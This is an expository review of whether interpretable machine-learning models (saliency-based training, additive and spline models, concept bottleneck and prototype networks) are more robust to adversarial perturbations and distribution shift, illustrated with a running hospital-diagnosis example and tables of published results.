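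Srinivas and colleagues also proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. In their example of cats and dogs, those parts are the animals, because they assume the backgrounds are unrelated to the label. At the first hospital, the scanner marker carries information about the diagnosis, so the best possible classifier's gradient would highlight the marker too.

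### The linear case and its limits

For a linear model, robustness and the match between gradient and input can be exactly the same number. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, showed this for a model that computes w·x and takes the sign:

distance to the decision boundary = |w·x| / ‖w‖

alignment = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

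The gradient ∇f of this model is w, so the two formulas agree. For a patient with a lesion size of 0.5 and a marker of +1, the diagnosis model 2x₁ + 3x₂ gives a score of 4, and both quantities equal 4/√13, or about 1.11. For the model that uses lesion size alone, both equal 0.5. The model with the shortcut is therefore harder to fool on this patient, and its gradient matches the input better.

Adding a constant to the score makes the distance and the alignment unequal. If the hospital subtracted 2 from every score to reduce false alarms, the distance would fall to 0.55 while the alignment stayed at 1.11. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the general distance formula, which includes this constant.

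Many deep networks are linear only within small regions, each with its own constant term, and the nearest decision boundary may lie outside the region that contains the image. That boundary also depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, whereas a heat map usually shows the gradient for one class. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different levels of robustness and found that median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet model, however, they found no correlation between alignment and robustness across images. A clear heat map for one photograph therefore doesn't show that the model is hard to fool on that photograph.

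Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why the maps also become sparser. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the most that the attacker can take off a linear model's score is

largest loss of score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Every small weight adds to this loss, so training against the attack favours models with fewer small weights. Lunk and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit where the data and the network grow infinitely large and the budget shrinks to zero. In their experiments, adversarial training also made the gradients of deeper networks sparser, even at small budgets that barely reduced accuracy. But sparsity did not increase when the budget limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the change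 instead of the change to each pixel. Some of the clarity of these maps therefore comes from the type of attack the developer chose.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares several qualities of gradient maps under ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that smooths the network's internal representations. The table shows the results for small colour photographs.

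| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity of the map (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to the output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness by ROAD (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the pictures, in line with the max-sensitivity results of Yeh and colleagues. But the maps became less stable on the measure by Agarwal and colleagues, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. This may be partly because a robust model's output changes less, which makes the divisor smaller and the ratio larger.

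Across three data sets and two explanation methods, adversarial training raised the ROAD score, a measure of faithfulness, in three of six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. ROAD also depends on how quickly a model loses accuracy as pixels are removed, so scores for different models are hard to compare.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary models and 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones. The clearer maps raised trust even though the adversarially trained models made about twice as many mistakes on clean pictures.

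In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested whether robust models have more faithful attribution maps. They compared an ordinary neural network with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian neural network, which tracks uncertainty about its weights. They applied six attribution methods to everyday photographs and three sets of medical images. On the everyday photographs, deletion and insertion tests gave conflicting results. Grad-CAM, for example, did worse than random on deletion but was the only method to beat random on insertion.

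Nielsen and colleagues therefore proposed a test that removes no pixels. It repeatedly adds a faint copy of the attribution map a to the image:

next image = current image + 0.1 × a

The faster accuracy falls compared with adding random noise, the more faithful the map. Neither type of robust model was consistently better across methods and data sets, although the Bayesian network did best with plain gradients, one of the two most faithful methods on this test.

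The test closely resembles an adversarial attack, which weakens the evidence from this result. Gradients show which changes affect the output fastest, so they score well on the test almost by design, while a robust model can score lower because it resists the change. The networks also had not been adversarially trained, so the findings may not apply to models that have.

Robust gradients have one practical advantage. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a developer can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, but a robust classifier's gradients are harder to alter because the attack used in training depends on them. Altering them is still possible, though. If the diagnosis model rounded the marker to +1 or −1 before using it, small changes to the marker would no longer help an attacker, but the gradient would be (2, 0),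 hiding the marker as the sine curve in the previous section did.

### Whether readable gradients make a model robust

Some researchers have tried to make models more robust by making their gradients easier to interpret. Many attacks use the gradient, so *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) hypothesised that smoother gradients with fewer extreme values would be easier to interpret and harder to exploit. The usual penalty is similar to the one in the previous section, but it applies to the squared gradient of the prediction error with respect to every input feature, so nobody has to mark unwanted features.

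Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with a gradient penalty resisted attacks designed to fool other models. Attacks on the penalised networks themselves produced mistakes that people found more reasonable. Because the penalty also makes the output less sensitive to small changes, these results do not show that interpretability caused the robustness.

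Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two. They penalised large gradients and also rewarded gradients that pointed in the same direction as a target heat map:

training loss = prediction error − λ₁ × cos(gradient, target map) + λ₂ × ‖gradient‖

The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, an ordinary network, or the adversarially trained network with the pixels scrambled. The table shows accuracy on small colour photographs. An attack of 4/255 can change each colour value by up to about 1.6% of its range.

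| Training | Clean | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on gradients for all classes, no target map | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Scrambled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Scrambled, unreadable maps worked slightly better than maps from an ordinary network, so most of the gain over ordinary training seems to come from smaller gradients. Maps from the robust network added another 17 points against the weaker attack. Noack and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the maps, noting that smoother maps worked better than plain gradients from the same robust network. But the maps may also have transferred that network's learned resistance to attacks. Noack and colleagues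 acknowledge that the method is not a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network first.

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reported gains from using heat maps during training, with larger gains from finer maps.

### An interpretable model of emotion in music

A model that is interpretable by design might be more robust without any gradient penalty. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested this with models that rate the emotions in film music. The interpretable one, a concept bottleneck model, first scored seven musical qualities, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then calculated eight emotion ratings from those scores with a linear formula.

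Hoedt and colleagues compared it with two opaque networks. One predicted emotions directly. The other had the same seven-unit bottleneck but no training on what the units should mean, which controlled for the difference in architecture. They also made an adversarially trained version of each opaque network, and trained each of the five models ten times from different starting weights.

The attack changed the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, in up to 1,000 small steps to push the predicted emotions as far as possible from the listeners' ratings. The interpretable model's errors increased much less than those of either opaque network, and about as much as those of the adversarially trained versions. The interpretable model did not need the extra computation of generating attacks during training.

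The interpretable model needed more human work, however. The emotion data contained only 360 excerpts, but the model also learned from 5,000 clips whose musical qualities musicians had rated. The opaque networks were not trained on these clips, so the interpretable model's robustness may come from the additional data rather than the readable concepts. Training an opaque network on the same clips and ratings, without forcing its predictions through the concepts, would help separate the two explanations.

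The interpretable model was also less accurate on clean music. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the listeners' ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the opaque networks. The differences in robustness were statistically significant, but the test seems to have treated 360 results as independent when they came from 36 excerpts and ten training runs. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and one task. They also used only one type of attack, and other researchers have broken many defences that seemed robust at first.

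### Why resistance to small changes may not help at a new hospital

Adversarial training protects against small changes to each input. A correlation shift changes how often a feature goes with the right answer, and it need not alter any individual input. In Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical example, one feature matches the answer 95% of the time and is hard to attack, while many weak features together give over 99% accuracy but are easy to attack. Adversarial training selects a model that relies on the 95% feature alone. If that feature were a scanner marker that became random elsewhere, the robust model's accuracy would fall to 50%, while a model using only the weak features would still be over 99% accurate.

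The same conflict appears in the diagnosis example. Suppose an attacker at the first hospital can change lesion size and the marker by up to 0.25 each.

| Model | Gradient | First hospital, no attack | First hospital, attack | Second hospital, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ | (2, 3) | 96.0% | 92.8% | 65.1% |
| Same, with the marker rounded | (2, 0) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 65.1% |
| Marker alone | (0, 1) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
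| Lesion size alone | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

The model that performs best at the second hospital is the easiest to attack at the first. Among linear models, the one with the highest accuracy under this attack uses only the marker. It has the sparsest possible gradient, and its explanations are perfectly stable and faithful.

A larger budget would not solve the problem. The attacker would need a budget of 2 to turn a marker of −1 into +1, and that is also enough to make a typical healthy patient's lesion measurement look like a typical diseased patient's. Training against large changes to the marker alone would work, but the developer would first have to know that the marker was the shortcut.

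## Interpretable models on tabular data under shift

Readable models suit tabular data, such as patient records or house sales, better than images because each column already has a meaning that a person can attach to a weight or a curve. They also give up little accuracy on such data. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which opaque models did best on 14 of 20 data sets, but were only slightly ahead of the strongest additive models. If readable models also lose less accuracy when conditions change, developers would have a reason to prefer them even when nobody plans to read them. There are grounds to expect this under diversity shift, where a model receives inputs unlike those in its training data.

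### Predictions where there are no data

A decision tree divides the range of each feature into intervals and usually predicts the average training answer within each one. As *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) explains, an input beyond the training range gets the constant from the outermost interval, however far away it is. Suppose the true answer is 2x, the training data cover x from 0 to 10, and the last interval runs from 9 to 10. The tree predicts about 19 both in that interval and at x = 15, where the true answer is 30. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so their predictions are also constant beyond the training range.

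A linear model would predict 30 correctly. But if the true answer levelled off at 20, the linear model would be wrong by 10 and the tree by only 1. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) reports that the predictions of two earlier methods, which fit lines inside a tree's intervals, "exploded" on some data sets when test values lay far outside the training range. PILOT avoids this by deliberately keeping predictions flat beyond the edge of the range. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) instead lets the model's stated uncertainty grow as inputs move away from the data. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) points out that every guarantee about extrapolation rests on some additional assumption. It assumes that the relationship becomes simple near the edge of the data once both variables are suitably rescaled.

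Additive structure helps with a different problem, unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. Suppose the training data contain small country houses at an average of €100,000, large country houses at €180,000 and small city houses at €250,000, but no large city houses. An additive model predicts

large city = large country + small city − small country = 180,000 + 250,000 − 100,000 = €330,000

A single decision tree would probably split on location first, because location makes the larger difference. Its city branch would contain only small houses, so it would predict €250,000 for a large city house. The additive model does better if size adds about as much to the price in the city as in the country. If large city houses actually sold for €260,000, the tree would be closer.

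Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved that additive models can extrapolate to new combinations of feature values when the true relationship is additive, each feature's own distribution stays roughly the same, and no feature is nearly a copy of a combination of others. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to some relationships in which features interact, provided each feature stays within its observed range.

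### One-feature lines against black boxes

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) tested extremely simple models on nine scientific data sets, with targets such as the strength of concrete, the melting point of compounds and the weight of fish. They grouped similar cases into clusters and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing, so that the test inputs differed from the training inputs. They made ten of these splits for each data set, plus ten random splits for comparison.

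Each readable model was a straight line based on one feature, which a program had constructed. The program raised the original features to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied between two and five of the results. It repeated this 500,000 times per split and kept the product that correlated best with the target in the validation data. One such product for concrete was

cement^(1/2) × age in days^(1/4) / (fine aggregate^(1/2) × water^(3/2))

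The black boxes, a random forest and a small neural network, used all the original features. Muckley and colleagues divided each model's root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the true values, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average.

| Test data | Median error, one-feature lines | Median error, black boxes | Share of comparisons the lines won |
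|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases (interpolation) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Unfamiliar clusters (extrapolation) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 40% |

On unfamiliar clusters, the linear models' error rose by 0.14 and the black boxes' by 0.44. Judged by the performance drop alone, the linear models were far more robust, but their final error was still about 5% higher because they had started with twice the error. Neither kind of model extrapolated well. The typical R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for, was about 0.34 for the linear models and 0.41 for the black boxes.

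The lines almost always beat the black boxes on fish weight and on the heat capacity of molecules, where the constructed features followed the target closely. The argument about straight lines predicts this. But the lines also had an advantage unrelated to readability, because the program picked each feature by its performance on the validation cluster, which the black boxes never used. A feature that works in two different clusters is more likely to work in a third. Muckley and colleagues ran the black boxes at default settings because tuning for interpolation can harm extrapolation, but they could have tuned them on the validation cluster. When they gave the black boxes the constructed feature as an extra input, extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases, so an opaque model can gain some of the same benefit.

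Short formulas are also not always meaningful. The best product for melting points includes the fourth root of a space group number, a catalogue number for a type of crystal symmetry. The term is easy to read but has no obvious physical interpretation.

### Rankings among readable models

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on 216 data sets, but they included only readable methods, so it can't show whether readable models are more robust than opaque ones. They tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 data sets and seven for yes-or-no classification on the other 79. They count these as 16 methods, although four, including decision trees, appear in both groups.

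On ordinary test data, the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model built by boosting, was clearly the best at predicting numbers. Billa and colleagues then created shifts by ranking the cases by target value and withholding each quarter in turn, for example the most expensive quarter of the houses. Relative to the other models, plain linear regression and decision trees did worse under these shifts. Generalised linear models, nearest neighbours (which averages the most similar training cases) and LASSO, a linear model with a penalty that removes weak features, did relatively better.

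Linear regression and LASSO both produce weighted sums, yet they moved in opposite directions. LASSO's penalty therefore seems to matter more than the readable form, although the penalty also makes the formula shorter. Decision trees fell, but their flat predictions alone do not explain this, because nearest neighbours rose even though it also cannot predict above the highest target value in the training data.

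Billa and colleagues report rankings under shift but not the size of the drops, so the top method may still have performed badly. R² would be hard to compare across test sets with different price ranges anyway. If house prices were spread evenly between 0 and 100, a model with an R² of 0.9 over the whole range would score −0.6 on the top quarter with the same mean squared error, because prices vary less there. A negative R² means the model did worse than predicting the average of the test cases.

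This shift is also not a pure diversity shift, because removing expensive houses lowers the average price of the remaining houses at every size, which distorts the link between size and price in the training data. In the classification tests, which changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two, the methods became harder to tell apart.

### A spline model against boosted trees

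Dimitriadis and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their interpretable model was a GA2M, which uses a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features. They built both from splines, which are short pieces of line or curve joined end to end. Their black box was LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees.

Removing cases at random would not have created a shift, so they used a search program to find difficult regions:

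1. The program chose a connected region inside the data and set aside every case in it for testing.
2. A simpler model, either nearest neighbours or support vector regression, trained on the remaining cases and predicted those in the region.
3. The program adjusted the region to make these predictions worse, and saved the region each time R² reached a new low.
4. After five runs, the researchers kept the regions whose R² fell in the lowest third of the range.

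They then measured how far the R² of the GA2M and LightGBM fell from ordinary test data to these regions. Over 22 data sets, the GA2M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488, bootstrap p = 0.006). The individual results varied widely.

| Data set | GA2M, ordinary → held-out region | LightGBM, ordinary → held-out region | GA2M's advantage in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
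| Laptop prices | 0.67 → −0.01 | 0.65 → −2.36 | 2.12 |
| Treasury | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.99 → −0.28 | 1.25 |
| Concrete strength | 0.93 → 0.75 | 0.91 → 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Houses | 0.81 → 0.57 | 0.84 → 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Bias correction | 0.92 → 0.11 | 0.93 → 0.75 | −0.67 |

The GA2M had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 data sets. If each model were equally likely to win, it would do this well only about 0.2% of the time. It also had the higher R² in the held-out regions on 16. But two data sets, laptop prices and treasury, account for 62% of the total advantage. Without them the average advantage is about 0.10, and the median over all 22 is about 0.12, so the typical advantage is about half the overall average or less.

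The laptop price data should probably have been excluded. Dimitriadis and colleagues began with 40 data sets and excluded those on which both models had an R² below 0 in the held-out regions, both scored above 0.9 there, or neither reached 0.5 on ordinary data. Both models scored below 0 on laptop prices. The paper reports that 13 data sets met these criteria but lists only 12, and laptop prices appears to be the thirteenth. Leaving it out reduces the average advantage to 0.158.

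A bigger concern is that the rule removed severe failures, which a test of robustness ought to reveal. Both models failed on two data sets about computer activity, but the GA2M did far worse, with R² values of −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on each. An R² of −232 means that the squared error was 233 times as large as if the model had always predicted the average. LightGBM had the smaller drop in R² on 12 of the 18 excluded data sets. Over all 40, the GA2M therefore had the smaller drop on 24, a result that chance alone would equal or beat about 13% of the time. The average drop over all 40 would be smaller for LightGBM by about 8, almost entirely because of the two computer-activity data sets.

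The search may also have favoured the GA2M. For 16 of the 22 data sets, the researchers used regions where nearest neighbours predicted poorly, which they considered the fairest choice. But nearest neighbours predicts from local averages, much as trees do, so those regions may be particularly hard for LightGBM. The GA2M's average advantage was 0.31 on those 16 data sets and 0.07 on the other six, whose regions were chosen because support vector regression predicted poorly there. Six data sets are too few to confirm this explanation, and the 16 include laptop prices and treasury.

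All the regions lay inside the data, so the models had to interpolate rather than extrapolate. The flat predictions that trees make beyond the training range would therefore matter much less here than in the 2x example. The GA2M's spline terms are also flat there, because the program clips each feature to its training range, although some simple linear terms continue beyond it.

### Readability or smoothness

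Dimitriadis and colleagues credit the smoothness of splines for much of the GA2M's advantage. They also argue that data are more likely to cover the possible values of one or two features than the combinations of all of them. Their GA2M differs from LightGBM in both respects, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations, though adding two more models would help.

| | Additive | Not additive |
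|---|---|---|
| Smooth or continuous | Spline GA2M | Gaussian process or neural network |
| Stepped | Explainable Boosting Machine | LightGBM |

If a smooth black box lost as little R² under shift as the GA2M, a model would not need to be readable to have the GA2M's advantage. If the Explainable Boosting Machine lost as little, smoothness would not be necessary, and the additive structure would be the more likely cause.

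A neural network's performance would be hard to predict. *Engression* (2023) warns that neural networks' predictions tend to become uncontrollable outside the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that the predictions of one common kind soon become linear there, which would work well if the true relationship were linear. Both results concern inputs beyond the range of the training data, not gaps within it, so researchers should test several kinds of smooth model.

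The GA2M was also less smooth than its description might suggest. Dimitriadis and colleagues include a penalty on rough curves in their formula but set its weight to zero. Any smoothness came from penalties on large weights and from the splines, some of which had only 4 knots (joining points) while others had 64. The researchers' plots show steep slopes and bends where there is no data.

Nor is the model very readable. The earlier GA2M method selected the most useful pairs of features, but this one includes every pair. With d features, a reader must inspect

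number of plots = d + d(d − 1)/2

The concrete data have 8 features, which gives 36 plots, and a data set with 50 features would need 1,275. The reader must also combine the plots, because part of a feature's effect can move from its curve into one of its surfaces without changing any prediction. Dimitriadis and colleagues tried a version with curves alone, which would be far easier to read, but it did worse on all the data sets they tried. We can therefore learn little from their comparison under shift about additive models that a person could check in an afternoon.

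### Natural shifts and shortcuts

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the population changes in ways that arise in practice, for example from one racial group to another in predicting diabetes. It tests 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and training methods designed for robustness. The drop in accuracy for well-tuned boosted trees ranged from 1.3 percentage points, for predicting income in other regions, to 34.5, for predicting students' answers at other schools.

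No method consistently beat boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness reduced the drop in accuracy under shift mainly by being less accurate on familiar data. Similarly, the drop for Muckley and colleagues' linear models was small partly because their error on familiar data was already large. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.81. The drop was larger where the proportion of positive cases changed more, and that change and accuracy on familiar data together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data.

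If accuracy before a shift also predicted accuracy after it for readable models, a developer who wanted accuracy after a shift would usually do best to choose the model that was most accurate before it, readable or not. But none of the 19 methods in TableShift was linear or additive, so its results don't show whether such models are an exception. *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo et al., 2026) repeated the test on three of the tasks with nine newer models pretrained on many other tables. It found the same link between performance before and after the shift, but these models are not readable by design either. Running an Explainable Boosting Machine and a spline GA2M on all 15 tasks would be a useful next step and would take little compute.

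Neither benchmark isolates correlation shift, which Dimitriadis and colleagues leave to future work. The reasons for expecting additive or smooth models to do well don't apply to this kind of shift. The diagnosis model is linear, and therefore additive and smooth, but it loses 31 points at the second hospital, even though it doesn't have to interpolate across gaps in its training data or extrapolate outside the range of that data.

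### Equally accurate models that differ under shift

The scanner marker improves accuracy at the first hospital, so any effective training method will use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this kind of failure from one in which the training data don't favor a bad model over a good one. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in use, and the random starting point can determine which one the developer gets.

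Suppose the first hospital records lesion size twice, once from a radiologist and once from software, and the two figures always agree there. At the second hospital, the software reads 1 unit too high. Three models that use lesion size alone would then perform as follows:

| Source of lesion size | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.1% | 84.1% |
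| Average of the two | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| Software | 84.1% | 73.9% |

These models agree on the diagnosis of every patient at the first hospital, so no test on those patients could separate them. At the second hospital, the radiologist and software versions disagree about 24% of patients. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between two fixed models can change arbitrarily when the inputs shift. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found the same with five programs that behaved identically with 5 jobs to complete but had different success rates with 6 to 10.

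Simplicity does not protect a model against shift, since all three diagnosis models are linear. D'Amour and colleagues also include simple models among their examples. Readable models do make it easier to choose, because an engineer who knows that the software needs recalibrating can pick the radiologist's version without any data from the second hospital. With opaque models, the engineer would have to run tests designed to separate the two measurements.

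Another practical advantage of simple models is that programs can list or approximate the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these sets for small decision trees and linear models in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A single small model can be fragile. Hsu and colleagues proved that changing one feature per case can sharply raise the error of a short list of rules that each check one yes-or-no feature. But an organisation that has the whole set can switch to another model without retraining when it discovers a problem. The paper also proves that models in the set remain close to the best under small shifts. Disclosing more models reduces privacy, however, because each one gives an attacker more information about the training data.

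Moving from the first hospital to the second is a substantial shift, and the tolerance limits which alternative models are available. Hsu and colleagues mention typical tolerances of 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The model that uses lesion size alone is 12 points worse than the best at the first hospital, so it would not be in the set. A model that reduces the marker's weight from 3 to 1.2 would be, because it loses only about 3 points there. It would gain about 15 points at the second hospital, but nobody would have a reason to switch to it based on the first hospital's records.

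## Concept and prototype models under shift

A single pixel, unlike a column in a table, has no meaning on its own, so interpretable image models first compute meaningful features and then classify from them. In a concept bottleneck model, such as the music model of Hoedt and colleagues, these features are scores for named concepts. In a prototype network, they are similarities to parts of training images.

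### From picture to concepts to class

The standard reference for the design is Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their bird classifier works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the photograph into 112 scores, one for each concept, such as "black wings" or "curved beak".
2. For each of 200 species, a linear head multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results.
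3. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

class score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Suppose a species has a weight of 3 for red wings and −2 for a hooked beak. A photograph with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 for these concepts gives a total of 2.3. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is hooked can change the second score to 1, which lowers the total to 0.7, and another species may now have the highest total. The ability to make such corrections is one of the design's main attractions. In a second application, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten concept scores with the correct values reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

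Developers need training pictures with concept labels, and they can train the two parts in different ways. An independent bottleneck learns the head from the correct concept labels. A sequential one learns it from the scores that the finished first part produces. A joint one learns both parts together:

training loss = class error + λ × concept error

With a small λ, training can bend the concept scores to improve the classification, even if they then match their names less well.

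A prototype network stores numerical codes for patches of training pictures. It compares patches of a new picture with these codes, and a linear head weighs the similarities. The explanation has the form "this wing resembles that wing in a training picture". But nobody has labelled the stored patch as a wing, so the reader has to guess whether the network matched the patches on shape, colour or something else.

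### Birds on new backgrounds

The best-known evidence that bottlenecks improve robustness comes from the same 2020 paper, which tested them under a correlation shift with the background as the shortcut. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. For example, robins might all appear against the sky in the training pictures and on grassy plains in the test pictures.

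| Model | Error, original photographs | Error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The researchers trained separate models for the two columns, so the difference between the columns is not strictly a performance drop. But the order reverses, with the standard model the most accurate on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on shuffled backgrounds.

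Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to species sharing concepts. If 40 species have black wings, black wings appear in training against 40 types of background, so they aren't tied to any single one. The bottlenecks still misclassified about half of the birds. Their concept scores were about 93% accurate, which means that about eight of the 112 concepts were wrong in an average picture.

A noisy version of the diagnosis example shows why the gain is only partial. Suppose the model receives a measurement m instead of lesion size x₁, where m is x₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A standard model predicts the disease from m and the scanner marker x₂. A bottleneck model learns the most accurate linear estimate of its one concept, lesion size, and diagnoses the disease if that estimate is above 0.

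| Model | Formula | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | m + 2.94x₂ | 95.2% | 54.1% |
| Bottleneck | 0.54m + 0.41x₂ | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Measurement alone | m | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The bottleneck uses the marker even though its only concept is a legitimate medical feature. At the first hospital, patients with a marker of +1 tend to have larger lesions, so the marker helps the bottleneck estimate lesion size when the scan is unclear. The marker has much less influence than in the standard model, and the drop shrinks from 41 points to 15.

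*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a lower error on the shuffled backgrounds, 41.6%, for a model that also learns how concepts relate to one another and to the classes. Its figures for the older bottlenecks come from the 2020 paper, so other differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

Koh and colleagues called their test a toy experiment and did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust. Recent tests with other kinds of shift support that caution.

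### Corrupted photographs

Rain, dead pixels and compression make concepts harder to recognise without changing which concepts belong to which species. In the University of Mannheim study *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three concept models on such damage. All three start from CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on pictures and captions from the web, which turns each picture into an embedding of 512 numbers. A concept layer converts the embedding into concept scores, and a linear head uses the scores to predict a class. Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM build their concepts from words, while DCBM builds them from groups of similar image crops.

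The researchers fixed every part of the models using clean pictures, then applied ten types of corruption to the pictures at five levels of severity. For comparison, they included a linear probe, a linear classifier that works directly on the embedding without concepts. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. The figures for corrupted pictures are for the middle level of severity.

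| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |

The linear probe was more accurate than every concept model in all four columns. On ImageNet, the probe's performance dropped by 23.0 points and the concept models' by 22.3 to 24.7, so the bottleneck made little difference to robustness there. On the bird photographs, the probe lost 22.3 points and the concept models lost between 26.9 and 40.7.

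The explanations changed even more than the predictions. At the highest severity, the top-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images, depending on the model, while accuracy was still between 27% and 35%. So each model classified at least 14% of the images correctly even though the top-scoring concept had changed. A user who checked the prediction against the explanation could reject a correct prediction, or accept a wrong one because its concepts sounded reasonable.

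Zhang, Prasse and colleagues locate most of this damage in the concept layer, because the embeddings of clean and corrupted copies of a picture still pointed in broadly the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.72 and never fell below 0.59 for any type of corruption on ImageNet. The concept layer can magnify small changes. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the leading concept's raw score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. DCBM divides each score by its normal spread, here 0.00003, so the value passed to the head fell from +4.4 to +1.6, and the prediction changed to an egret.

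This account fits the explanations better than it fits the loss of accuracy. A cosine similarity of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees, which is not a small change. The linear probe has no concept layer to magnify changes in the embedding, yet it lost as much accuracy on ImageNet as the concept models did. Much of the useful information must therefore already be missing from the embedding, or be in a form that a head trained on clean pictures cannot use.

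Some concepts moved much less than others, which suggested a partial repair. For each concept, the researchers measured

concept shift = average of |score on corrupted picture − score on clean picture|

Removing the concepts that shifted most and retraining the head on clean pictures raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures by 0.7 to 1.3 points and on corrupted bird pictures by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The largest gain came from keeping only a quarter of DCBM's bird concepts, which lowered accuracy on clean pictures by half a point. Random selections of the same size never helped, so the benefit came from choosing stable concepts rather than from having fewer. Even then, DCBM reached only about 45% on corrupted birds, compared with the probe's 59%.

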